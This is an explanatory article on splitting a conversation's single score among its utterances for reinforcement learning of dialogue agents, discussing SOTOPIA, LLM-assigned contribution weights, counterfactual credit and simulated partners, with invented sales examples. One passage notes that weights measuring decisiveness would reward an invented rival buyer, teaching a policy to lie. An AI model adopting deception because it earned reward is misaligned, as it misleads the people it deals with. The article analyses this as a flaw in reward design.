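# Splitting a conversation's score among its utterances: contribution weights estimated by language models and how reliable they are

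## One score for a whole conversation

Credit assignment means deciding how much each action contributed to a later outcome. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Pignatelli and Ferret (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this feedback is usually noisy and late, and carries little or no information about causes. The same problem now arises with language models that hold conversations. An AI agent may haggle over a price or coach a student across dozens of messages, after which a person or a program gives the whole conversation a single score. Training works on individual messages, so that score has to be divided among them. Since 2025, a common method has been to show a language model the full transcript and ask it for each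 message's contribution weight, a number for how much that message mattered to the result.

As an example, an AI agent in training is selling a dresser and wants at least $170 for it. In three utterances, it asks what the buyer needs (u1), offers free delivery (u2), and names a price of $180 (u3). The buyer accepts, and the conversation scores 8 out of 10. All the numbers in this example are invented, including any that later sections add.

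An utterance is one message by one speaker, and each of the agent's utterances is one action. A turn is an agent's utterance plus the partner's reply, so u1 and the buyer's answer to it make up the first turn. (Many papers use "turn" for any single message.) The whole conversation is an episode, and the 8 is its episode score, written G. The policy is the language model being trained, which takes the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each possible next utterance. A reward is the number that training attaches to an action. Credit assignment is the step that converts G into rewards for the agent's individual utterances.

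### Why the score comes at the end

Often a conversation can't be scored until it ends, because the outcome, such as a sale, isn't known before then. Developers of dialogue systems have long used task success as the reward. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) follows that practice and warns that in complex dialogues it can make the link between actions and rewards hard to learn. For bargaining, *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) has a language model read the conversation and decide whether the buyer and seller had reached a deal by the end. In customer service, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) takes the reward from a simulated customer, who gives one satisfaction score after the last message, based on whether the problem was resolved and on the customer's final mood.

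With human partners the single score is typically a survey answer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, note that such scores are easy to gather at scale, since one only has to ask people afterwards how the conversation felt. They worked with CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations that last 31 minutes on average, and used the answer to one question about how positive or negative the participant had felt overall. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which uses the same collection, gives the average length as 159 messages. One survey answer therefore has to stand for all of them. Asking for a rating after every message would be the obvious remedy, but in therapy, teaching or companionship, according to the same work, raters give feedback only on the session as a whole. (It is also hard to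 see how a therapy session could survive a request for a mark after every sentence.)

### SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment

Much of the evidence on splitting episode scores comes from conversations in which a language model gives the final score. These conversations take place in the SOTOPIA setting (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), where two players, usually both language models, take on characters with names, jobs, personalities and secrets. Both know the scenario, but each knows only its own goal. In one scenario, a person is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so they cannot both succeed completely. In another, two friends are camping on a cold night with a single blanket; one wants to share it and the other wants to keep it.

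The characters take turns. They can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, stay silent or leave, and the episode ends when one of them leaves or after twenty moves. A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the mark is for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | how far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | natural behaviour that fits the character |
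| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | new and important information gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether the tie with the other character got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | gains and losses |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | secrets given away |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | breaches of norms or laws |

The goal mark matters most here. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses it as G, and much of what is known about contribution weights in training comes from that paper's experiments.

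The 90 scenarios, with five pairs of characters each, make 450 tasks. Zhou and colleagues chose the twenty tasks that were most difficult for GPT-4 as the hard subset, while later work counts 14 hard scenarios. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, run these 14 with five pairs each, which gives 70 tasks, and Yu and colleagues run them with ten pairs each. On the original twenty tasks, people talking to other people averaged 6.15 for goal completion, and GPT-4 talking to people averaged 4.85.

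Those marks came from GPT-4 as well, so the episode score in SOTOPIA is one model's opinion of a transcript. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with those of human raters on 200 episodes. When language models played the characters, the correlation for goal completion was a respectable 0.71, far higher than the 0.22 for keeping secrets. Where GPT-4 and the raters disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher mark. The gap can be large. Yu and colleagues report that their best agent's average goal score on the hard scenarios was 7.81 from GPT-4o and 5.89 from human raters.

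The score also depends on the choice of judge and partner. That agent's score ranged from 7.35 to 8.25 across five judging models with the same conversation partner, and from 6.38 to 7.75 across five partners with the same judge. Gong and colleagues later tested the published version of the agent with a newer judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, and a small partner model. It scored 4.79 on the full set of scenarios, compared with the 8.57 that Yu and colleagues had reported. Goal scores from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the set-ups match. Even within one set-up, a judging model may give different scores to nearly identical dialogues, as Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*.

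Model judges did better in *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games with definite winners and losers. A language model scored the players on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and in 92.5% of comparisons the player with the better result also had the better overall score (ties counted as half). But the transcripts contained the results, so the test is good evidence that a model can recognize a stated outcome and much weaker evidence that it can judge how far someone succeeded in comforting a friend. Any error in G carries over when G is divided among utterances. If the dresser sale should have scored 6 instead of 8, even a perfect division of the 8 gives the utterances two points too many in total.

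### How rewards change the policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an action, and the action receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. After thousands of adjustments, the policy favours whatever earned rewards, whether or not the developers intended it.

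"Well-rewarded" needs a standard of comparison. A reward of 6 is good news in a hard negotiation and bad news in an easy one. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without it. The policy produces a group of candidate answers to the same question, each candidate gets a reward, and the group's own average serves as the standard:

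advantage of a candidate = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes a candidate more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a candidate gets the same advantage. The method spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher says R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models.

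For conversations, Yu and colleagues apply GRPO to one point in the dialogue at a time. After the buyer has answered u1, for example, the policy generates several possible next utterances. Their experiments use sixteen, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an offer of free delivery gets a reward of 7, two bland replies get 5 each, and a rude one gets 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The policy shifts towards offering delivery and away from rudeness, and the bland replies stay where they were. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and that moment would not change the policy. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness of GRPO.

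The 7, the 5s and the 3 are predictions from a reward model and don't come directly from G. At most one of the candidates was ever part of a finished conversation, so the others have no episode score. Yu and colleagues therefore use a separate model that takes the conversation up to a given point plus a candidate utterance and predicts that utterance's reward. This model is trained on finished conversations in which each of the agent's utterances already has a number, so the whole procedure depends on how those numbers were derived from G.

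### Giving every utterance the whole score

The least laborious way is not to divide G at all. In the dresser sale, u1, u2 and u3 each get 8.

A remark about the weather between u1 and u2 would also get 8, as much as the offer of free delivery, even if the buyer ignored it and the sale went through as before. In a second hypothetical conversation, the seller again asks about the buyer's needs and offers free delivery, but then demands $320 and refuses to lower the price. The buyer walks away and the episode scores 1, so the offer of free delivery gets 1 too, though it was as sensible as it was the first time. Over the two conversations, free delivery averages 4.5 and the weather remark 8, so a reward model trained only on these scores would rate the remark higher.

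Longer tasks make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes an agent that makes one wrong call to an outside tool at turn 3 and then dozens of correct moves, which all receive the same penalty as the mistake. Wang and colleagues instead object that utterances have different purposes, which a uniform reward for the final goal overlooks. For example, an opening question like u1 is meant to find something out rather than to close the sale.

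In principle, the errors could average out over enough conversations. The weather remark would turn up in failures about as often as in successes, so its average score would fall to that of conversations in general, while the average for free delivery would end up above it. Zhang calls equal credit for every token crude but workable on shorter sequences. But averaging out the errors takes many conversations, because dialogues hardly ever repeat, and the same offer arrives in different words, to a different buyer, after a different opening. Training with GRPO adds another problem. Much of the variation in G comes from things that have little to do with any one utterance, such as an easy goal or a cooperative partner. A reward model that has learned mostly to recognise easy conversations will give nearly the same reward to all the candidates at a given point, since they share the goal and the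 partner. GRPO subtracts the part these rewards have in common, and the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

Yu and colleagues tested using the whole conversation's score as the reward for every utterance. They started with an agent that had only learned to imitate conversations by GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning with this reward lowered the agent's goal-completion score from 6.76 to 5.61 on the hard scenarios and from 7.80 to 6.76 on the full set. They also used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from the imitating agent, without further training. This gave 6.79 on the hard scenarios, practically the same as no picking, although this test distinguished only weakly between the various reward schemes.

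Yu and colleagues define this baseline in two ways. Their main text gives each utterance the full G, but an appendix gives each one G divided by the number of utterances the agent made. Both definitions score all utterances within an episode equally, but the second makes the scores depend on the episode's length. Under it, each of the three utterances in the dresser sale gets about 2.7, while a seller who took ten utterances to reach the same 8 would get 0.8 for each. The reward model would therefore also learn to give higher scores to utterances from short conversations. It is not clear which definition produced the 5.61, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

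## What it means for an utterance to have contributed

The dresser sale scored 8, and three utterances have to share it. If the shares must add up to the score, there is one equation, w1 + w2 + w3 = 8, and three unknowns. Shares of 2, 3 and 3 satisfy it, and so do 0, 8 and 0, or −4, 10 and 2. An agent that makes twenty utterances has twenty unknowns and still one equation. More transcripts don't help by themselves, because each new score arrives with a new set of utterances. (Some methods drop the requirement that the shares add up, which leaves no equation at all.)

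We would learn more by repeating the conversation without the offer of free delivery. But a real buyer would already know the dresser, the price and the seller, so the second conversation would not start from the same point. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, had the same problem when they looked for turning points in crisis counselling. They had no labelled examples and could not observe in real data what would have followed a different reply.

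The usual way around this is to compare many different conversations, but that can fail. Zhang proves that a record of texts, actions and outcomes may not determine even whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose a human selling the dresser can see which buyers came without a car, offers free delivery to exactly those buyers, and sells to everyone. If the buyers without cars would have left without the offer, and the others would have bought either way, the offer helps on average. If the buyers without cars would have bought anyway, and the others would have taken free delivery as a sign that something was wrong with the dresser, the offer hurts on average. The transcripts and scores are the same in both cases.

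An AI agent that sees only the text avoids this problem, because its choice of words can't depend on a car that nobody mentioned. Estimating the offer's effect would still take many conversations with the same beginning, and the result would be an average over buyers. We still wouldn't know whether the offer mattered to this buyer.

### Compared with what?

An utterance's contribution is the difference between what happened and a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the utterance had been absent or different. Several counterfactuals are possible. Pignatelli and Ferret find that researchers agree on an informal idea of credit but have no formal definition to check their measures against. For u2, the offer of free delivery, three counterfactuals give three different contributions.

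Suppose we delete u2 and keep the rest. The transcript now consists of a question about the buyer's needs, an answer, a price of $180 and an acceptance. A judge who looks at the price will probably give it 8 again, in which case u2 counts as contributing nothing. This comparison measures only how much the judge's mark depends on u2. The buyer accepted when delivery was free, so the sale may have depended on u2 far more than the mark does.

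We could instead delete u2 and run the rest of the conversation again. The seller goes straight from the buyer's first answer to the price, and the buyer, who has heard nothing about delivery, may accept, haggle or leave. If these replays score 4 on average, u2 contributed 8 − 4 = 4. This figure depends on how the seller continues. An agent that always offers delivery when a buyer hesitates will make the offer one message later, so deleting u2 will lower its score only slightly.

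The third option is to put a typical utterance of the same speaker in u2's place. Reinforcement learning calls the resulting difference the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the conversation so far and a is the utterance. Q(s, a) is the average final score when the policy produces a and then continues as usual. V(s) is the average final score from s over all the utterances the policy could produce next, weighted by their probability. If the average final score is 7 after the delivery offer, u2, and 5 over all the utterances possible at that point, the advantage of u2 is 7 − 5 = +2.

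So u2 is worth 0, 4 or 2, and all three figures are correct. The advantage suits training best, because it indicates whether saying this more often would raise the score. It also changes as the policy changes. Once the policy offers delivery nearly every time, V(s) rises towards 7, and the advantage of the same words to the same buyer falls towards zero.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much a step's credit can depend on the agent used for comparison. In a small grid world, an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When the comparison was an agent that moves at random, all the steps earned nearly equal credit. The steps beyond the door earned almost nothing when the comparison was an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, because that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit went instead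 to the key, the door and the moves in the first room that the comparison agent would not have made.

Definitions of contribution also differ in how they treat chance. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "what would happen if" from "what would have happened if". The advantage measures the first, because it averages over all the buyers who might have written the same messages. The second concerns this particular buyer, with the same budget and mood, and changes only the seller's words. Most people who ask whether the offer caused the sale probably mean the second, which is harder to determine from a transcript.

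### Decisive, good, promising or lucky

Even with the comparison settled, "contribution" runs together four things.

An utterance is decisive if a lot depended on what the speaker said at that moment. Nguyen and colleagues measure this at each point where a counsellor is about to write. A language model drafts ten likely replies, a second model predicts for each how likely the person in crisis is to abandon the session, and the variance of those predictions is the score. In the dresser example, four candidate utterances worth 7, 5, 5 and 3 have a variance of 2, and four worth 5 each have a variance of zero. Real counsellors took about 102 seconds to reply at the tenth of moments that scored highest and about 95 at the tenth that scored lowest. The difference is small, but it suggests that the measure picks up something counsellors also notice. Decisiveness does not show whether an utterance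 helped or hurt, so an insult that ends a sale can be as decisive as an offer that makes one.

How good an utterance was is a separate matter. Let us call it good if a skilled and honest seller who knew all the facts, including the buyer's private limit, would have said it. It looked good if that seller would have said it knowing only the conversation so far. And the partner's reply was lucky if it was better than the utterance gave reason to expect. Any two of the four can come apart:

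| What comes apart | Case |
|---|---|
| Decisive, but not good | The seller invents a rival who will pay $200, and the buyer gives in at once. |
| Decisive, but looked trivial | The seller mentions in passing that nobody smokes in the house. The buyer has asthma and would otherwise have left. |
| Lucky, but not decisive | The seller says "Take your time", and just then the buyer's sister texts that she will pay half. Any other remark would have done as well. |
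| Looked good, but was not | The seller offers free delivery to a buyer who owns a van and now thinks the seller is desperate. |
| Good, but unlucky | The seller makes a sound offer that most buyers in this position would take. This one is stubborn and refuses. |
| Looked bad, but lucky | The seller demands $320, and the buyer agrees on a whim. |

An utterance can also be faultless and contribute nothing. Pignatelli and Ferret describe a task in which the first action determines the result, so every later action is optimal but has no effect. Similarly, a gracious thank-you after the buyer has agreed does not change the outcome.

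The example of the invented rival matters most when the weights are used for training. Yu and colleagues mention a misleading claim that secures a better deal as an example of how weakly an utterance's quality is related to success. If the contribution weight measures decisiveness, the lie gets a high weight, and a policy trained on such weights learns to lie. A weight that measures quality would be low, but it would not explain the score of 8.

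### The partner's share

A buyer's replies move the score as well, and the seller doesn't control them. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to separate the two. They treat everything outside the agent's control as the moves of an imaginary second player, whose moves have advantages of their own. In a conversation this player is the partner. The advantage of a reply is the expected final score just after it minus the expected final score just before it. If the only reward comes at the end, then

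G = expected score at the start + the agent's advantages + the partner's advantages

For the dresser sale, the account might look like this:

| Event | Change | Expected score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4 |
| u1: the seller asks what the buyer needs | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| The buyer gives a useful answer | +0.5 | 5 |
| u2: the seller offers free delivery | +2 | 7 |
| The buyer's reply is lukewarm | −1 | 6 |
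| u3: the seller names $180 | 0 | 6 |
| The buyer accepts without haggling | +2 | 8 |

The seller's utterances account for 2.5 points and the buyer's replies for 1.5. The other 4 are what such conversations score on average. By this reckoning, any method that divides the whole 8 among u1, u2 and u3 gives them 5.5 points too many. A good reply that the utterance made likely is no luck, since the expected score had already gone up when the seller spoke. Only the surprise goes to the buyer. (Where the expected scores come from is a separate problem, which the section on predicted success takes up.)

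Some methods give credit to actions that had no effect on the reward. Li and colleagues built a toy problem in which, on one branch, a coin flip determines the reward whatever the agent does afterwards, so the agent's last action on that branch deserves no credit. Of the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own method gave that action zero credit.

It is less clear what counts as the partner's doing. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, a new football player who makes mistakes throughout a game that her side wins because her teammate Megan is very strong. A simple learning method would reinforce everything Alice did. Subtracting the expected result doesn't help much, because nobody knew beforehand how good Megan was, so the expected result was an even chance of winning. They therefore add Megan's skill to the expectation after the game, which makes the win almost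 certain and leaves Alice's play with hardly any credit. This is legitimate only because Alice's play did not cause Megan's skill.

The same test applies to the stubborn buyer. If he arrived stubborn, it is fair to compare the seller with others who faced stubborn buyers, and his refusal should count only a little against the offer. If the seller's opening line annoyed him into being stubborn, his stubbornness should count against the seller. A transcript often doesn't show whether the buyer was already stubborn when the conversation began.

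### Looking back or looking ahead

Methods for conversations differ in whether they use retrospective or prospective credit. Retrospective credit is an utterance's part in the outcome that occurred. Prospective credit is the value of the outcomes the utterance made likely when the speaker said it.

Yu and colleagues favor retrospective credit, arguing that the quality of an utterance often depends on how the whole conversation unfolds. The opening question u1 could pass for small talk until the buyer's answer gives the seller the idea of free delivery. They also compared weights assigned with and without hindsight. When the language model was given the full transcript, the agent trained on its weights reached a goal score of 7.81 on the hard scenarios. When the model was given only the conversation up to each utterance, the agent reached 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent trained only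 to imitate. This is good evidence that hindsight makes a language model's weights more useful. It doesn't settle which kind of credit the weights ought to approximate, since the model without hindsight may have been bad at predicting what would come next.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the prospective side, objecting that retrospective weights undervalue utterances that achieve little at the time but prepare a later success. The objection seems weak where the success did follow, because a reader of the full transcript can see it. It is much stronger where the success never came. Under retrospective weights, a sound offer gets the blame for a failed sale when a stubborn buyer refuses it, and an absurd demand gets the credit for a good sale when the buyer accepts it on a whim.

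Feng and colleagues estimate prospective value by continuing conversations with a simulated partner. In one test, they replaced the language model's weights with this estimate alone, and the goal score on the hard scenarios rose from 6.68 to 6.89. This is weak support, because two results for the baseline differ by more than twice the gain. Feng and colleagues got 6.68 by rerunning the method of Yu and colleagues, who reported 7.17 with the same partner model, GPT-4o.

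In training, the difference between retrospective and prospective value is smaller than it sounds. A policy has to choose its words before the reply arrives, so training it requires prospective value. But the reward model's input is also limited to the conversation so far, so it learns roughly the average of the labels that similar utterances received in similar positions. If the delivery offer got a high weight in seven conversations where it worked and a low one in three where it didn't, the reward model will predict something in between, which is a forward-looking estimate. Retrospective labels can therefore serve a prospective purpose as long as their errors cancel. Errors that all point the same way, such as a habit of crediting the last offer before a deal, will not cancel. Someone who reviews a single conversation, such as a supervisor with a trainee, has nothing to average over, so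 the choice between retrospective and prospective value matters fully there.

### What a simulated partner can supply

When a language model plays the buyer, developers can run the conversations that did not take place. They can stop after the buyer's first answer, continue fifty times with u2 and fifty times without it, and compare the average scores. The difference gives a definite estimate of u2's contribution, and more runs make it more precise. In SOTOPIA the partner is usually a language model already, so the estimate is valid for the actual partner, provided that the model and its instructions stay the same. For human buyers the estimate is a guess, and its usefulness depends on how closely the simulator resembles them.

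Simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, which pushes agents' success rates above those achieved with humans. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds this in a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on a set of customer-service tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

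For sales conversations, the most telling evidence comes from Chen (2026). *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen had a simulator continue real conversations by writing the customer's next message, then had another language model classify both the real and simulated messages. The simulator was close for customers who eventually paid, but customers who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers weighed the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups and made the simulated buyers less accurate. Credit computed with such a simulator would overrate pushy utterances,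 because it is least accurate for the customers they drive away.

Removing u2 may also change the simulated buyer, although the comparison assumes that the buyer stays the same. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model uses the entire conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave open. For example, a simulated 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when he talks to a technically minded health coach, but fairly inactive when the coach is less technical. In the dresser sale, a simulated buyer who hears about free delivery might become someone without a car, while one who doesn't might own a van. The difference in score would then reflect both the offer and the change of buyer.

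To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people about traits that no conversation could change, such as their race, and found that the answers shifted with the conversation in several model families. Adding details to the instructions helped when the details were relevant to both the change and the outcome, as a car and a budget would be here. Less relevant details had mixed effects and sometimes made the bias worse.

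## How a language model is asked to assign the weights

A language model, called the attributing model, can assign contribution weights from the finished transcript alone, without a simulated buyer or a second conversation. Because it has no record of how the conversation would have gone with a different utterance, its weights are judgments about a text, and they depend on how the researchers word the request. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* warns that small changes in wording or format can change the resulting rewards considerably.

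### From ratings to rewards

Yu and colleagues use GPT-4o to play both characters in 100 scenarios, score the finished episodes and then act as the attributing model. The attributing model handles one character and one SOTOPIA dimension at a time. It receives the transcript, with each utterance numbered and labelled with the speaker's name, along with the character's goal and background and a description of the dimension. It does not receive the partner's private goal.

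The model then rates the importance of each of that character's utterances from 0 to 3. A 0 means the utterance had no impact on the outcome, a 1 or 2 means a moderate impact, and a 3 means a significant one. The model does not rate the partner's utterances.

Yu and colleagues refined the prompt against existing human annotations, but the published version still has loose ends. Its closing note allows scores between 0 and 10, and the rule for a 3 makes an exception for a key utterance "already identified", though no earlier step identifies one. Both look like remnants of earlier versions. (When Yu and colleagues tried a 10-point scale, it was no improvement.)

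The template has no field for the episode score, G, so the attributing model rates the utterances without knowing it. The multiplication comes afterwards:

r = G × weight

The weight is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 3 becomes a weight of 1. Suppose that in the dresser sale the model gives a 1 to the opening question (u1), a 2 to the offer of free delivery (u2) and a 3 to the price of $180 (u3). With G = 8, the rewards are 2.67, 5.33 and 8. They add up to 16, twice the score, because nothing in this scheme forces them to add up to G. Yu and colleagues call it direct attribution and compare it with three others, one of which they define in two ways:

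| Scheme | Rule | u1 | u2 | u3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | G × rating ÷ 3 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 8 | 16 |
| Scaled | G × rating ÷ sum of the ratings | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | 8 |
| Singular | G for the most critical utterance, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Uniform (main text) | G for every utterance | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Uniform (appendix) | G ÷ number of utterances | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 |

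The singular scheme uses a separate prompt, so the model may choose a different utterance from the one that got the 3. The table shows the case where it chooses the same one.

Giving every utterance the whole score ranked a remark about the weather above the offer of free delivery. Even rough ratings correct this mistake. The weather remark is rated 0, so it now gets 0. Free delivery gets 5.33 in the conversation that ended in a sale and, if the model rates it 2 again, 0.67 in the conversation that scored 1. Its average is 3, so it now ranks above the weather remark.

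The agent with direct attribution did best among those that Yu and colleagues trained on goal completion alone. They say this is because looser constraints give the attributing model more freedom to use its social reasoning. But according to their appendix, the scaled rewards are the direct ratings divided by their sum, so the model has the same freedom under both schemes. Within one conversation, the two schemes also rank the utterances identically and keep the same ratios between their rewards.

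The likelier explanation is that they differ between conversations. Suppose the seller had made seven more utterances, each with a rating of 1, and reached the same score. Direct attribution would still give 8 to the price, but scaled attribution would give it 1.85 (3 ÷ 13 of the 8 points) instead of 4. A reward model that learns from thousands of conversations is then trained on similar utterances with very different labels, and the differences depend more on the length of the conversation than on the utterance.

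### What the rules build in

The general instructions tell the model to consider only how critical an utterance was and to disregard its quality, so the lie about a rival buyer gets a 3 if it closes the sale.

For goal completion, Yu and colleagues add more specific rules that override the general scale. Under one of these rules, the model must judge an utterance by the other character's response, treating it as effective if the response is positive and ineffective if it is neutral or negative.

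The rule is easy to apply to a transcript, but it gives the speaker credit for the partner's share of the score. In the earlier account of the dresser sale, the offer of free delivery was worth 2 points and the price was worth nothing. But the partner gave the offer a lukewarm reply and accepted the price, so a model that follows the rule will rate the price higher, as in the ratings of 1, 2 and 3.

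The rule also penalises utterances whose benefit comes later. A seller might ask an awkward question about the buyer's budget, get a cool answer, and use the information five messages later to propose instalments. Yu and colleagues wait until the end of the conversation so that the model can recognise such connections. But a model that applies the rule literally will give the question less weight because of the cool answer.

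Under another rule, an utterance made after the character has reached its goal gets at most a 1, so that a thank-you doesn't get much credit for the success. The rule is harder to apply when a goal can be met to different degrees. The dresser's seller wants at least $170, so if the buyer offers $170 and the seller persuades him to pay $180, the goal was arguably met before the last $10. On a strict reading, the utterance that earned the extra money gets at most a 1.

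The highest rating, 3, should also go to only one utterance in most conversations, the one most relevant to the goal. A 3 therefore marks the most important utterance in its conversation rather than a fixed amount of influence, and even a dull conversation has one. A 3 in a dull conversation counts for less than a 3 in a good one only because the rating is multiplied by G.

### Mistakes without negative credit

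Since the ratings start at 0, an utterance can't have a negative weight, which matters most for blunders. In the failed sale that scored 1, the demand for $320 was clearly the most critical utterance. It deserves a 3 under the general instructions and gets a reward of 1, more than the 0.67 for the offer of free delivery in the same conversation. But it deserves a 0 under the rules for goal completion, because it made no progress and the buyer responded badly.

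The second reading is better, and the prompt gives it precedence. But this reading gives the demand that lost the sale the same weight as a remark about the weather. A reward model trained on such labels can learn that both are useless, but not that the demand does damage. Training with GRPO only partly fixes this. A reward of 0 is below average whenever the other candidates get more, so training will move the policy away from both utterances, but no more strongly from the demand than from the small talk.

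Multiplying by G also pushes all the rewards of a failed conversation close together. With G = 1, they lie between 0 and 1 whatever the ratings. Yu and colleagues intend this, because they want good utterances in failed conversations to get some recognition, but less than in successful ones. However, failed conversations then contribute very little to the differences that the reward model learns, even though they ought to be the best source of information about what not to say.

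Singular attribution has a more serious flaw. The attributing model is told to pick the utterance with the greatest impact on the goal, "whether it is bad or good impact", and the formula gives that utterance all of G. Suppose the seller demands $320, the buyer protests, and the seller apologises, offers delivery and settles for $165, for a score of 6. If the model picks the demand, the demand gets 6 and the utterances that saved the sale get nothing. A poor result for this scheme is therefore weak evidence against giving one utterance all the credit, since a version that picked the most helpful utterance might do better.

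### Adding relationship and knowledge

The full method of Yu and colleagues combines three dimensions: goal completion, relationship and knowledge. The attributing model rates the utterances on each dimension, and the method multiplies each rating by the episode's score on that dimension. Yu and colleagues added relationship and knowledge because rapport and information often help a character reach its goal indirectly. They left out other dimensions, such as keeping secrets, because they considered them too specific to particular tasks.

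Because relationship scores run from −5 to 5 and the other two from 0 to 10, Yu and colleagues rescale each reward before averaging:

rescaled reward = (reward − lowest reward in the dataset) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest values are those of the same dimension across all conversations. Suppose that the dresser sale scored 2 for relationship and 4 for knowledge, and that the rewards in the dataset fill the whole range of each scale. The result might look like this, with the attributing model's rating in brackets:

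| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1: asks what the buyer needs | 0.27 (1) | 0.57 (1) | 0.40 (3) | 0.41 |
| u2: offers free delivery | 0.53 (2) | 0.70 (3) | 0.13 (1) | 0.46 |
| u3: names $180 | 0.80 (3) | 0.50 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.43 |

For goal completion alone, the price received three times as much credit as the opening question. In the average, the three utterances receive nearly equal credit, with the delivery offer slightly ahead. The average includes credit for the information the question drew out, which the goal ratings mostly left out. But the average is no longer a share of the goal score, because a friendly remark that did nothing for the sale can receive as much credit as one that helped.

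Yu and colleagues give the three dimensions equal weight. Agents trained with other weightings reached lower goal scores, even when the goal itself counted double. Yu and colleagues also take the combined reward's lower variance and smoother distribution as a sign that it is a more reliable estimate than the single rewards. That argument is weak, because averaging any three imperfectly correlated ratings reduces their spread, even if the ratings are random.

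Relationship scores pose a separate problem because they can be negative. Suppose two friends quarrel over a blanket on a camping trip, one insults the other and later apologises, and the relationship score is −4. Under the dimension's description, a higher rating means the relationship improved and a lower one means it was harmed, so a model that follows the description rates the apology 3 and the insult 0. When these weights are applied to the score of −4, the apology gets −4 and the insult gets 0. If the model instead rates only importance, the insult gets −4, but an apology that mattered also gets a negative score. No pair of ratings from 0 to 3 makes the insult negative and the apology positive.

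This probably affects few of the training conversations. Agents that imitate them have average relationship scores between 2.5 and 3, so outright quarrels must be uncommon. The problem would matter much more in a collection of real disputes.

### Telling the model the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* describes a method called LLM-GELI, which gives OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript of a CANDOR video call and the call's score. The score is one participant's answer to a survey about the call. The model must then distribute this score over the other speaker's utterances, giving each important one a positive, negative or zero value, so that the values add up to the score.

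This method can give a mistake a negative weight. For the seller who demanded $320 and recovered to score a 6, the demand might get −5 and the other utterances a total of 11. Their larger total makes sense because they had to make up for the demand before they could produce a 6.

It is less clear whether the model should be given the score. A survey answer about feelings can be hard to guess from a polite conversation, and a model without it may give high ratings to utterances that failed to move the listener. But a model that is told the listener was unhappy will look for utterances to blame and, in a long conversation, will find some. The prompt used by Yu and colleagues leaves out the score, which avoids this hindsight, but the resulting ratings may be based on a different view of the outcome than the G that multiplies them.

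A second version of LLM-GELI adds descriptions of how the listener looked and sounded to the transcript, next to each utterance. Software measures the pitch and loudness of the listener's voice, whether the listener looked at the screen, nodded or smiled, and how strongly the listener's face suggested each of eight emotional states, including happiness and contempt. It then averages these measurements over each utterance and turns them into words. This version describes only the listener's reactions because the score measures the listener's feelings.

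In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other was done with school and had finished college. From the text alone, o3-mini gave the question neutral or slightly positive credit, as one might expect for a show of interest. When it also had descriptions of face and voice, it gave clearly negative credit, perhaps because the listener seemed uncomfortable, which a transcript would not have shown. The measurements can also mislead, since a program that classifies facial expressions may misclassify concentration as contempt, and describing the measurements in words loses some of their ambiguity.

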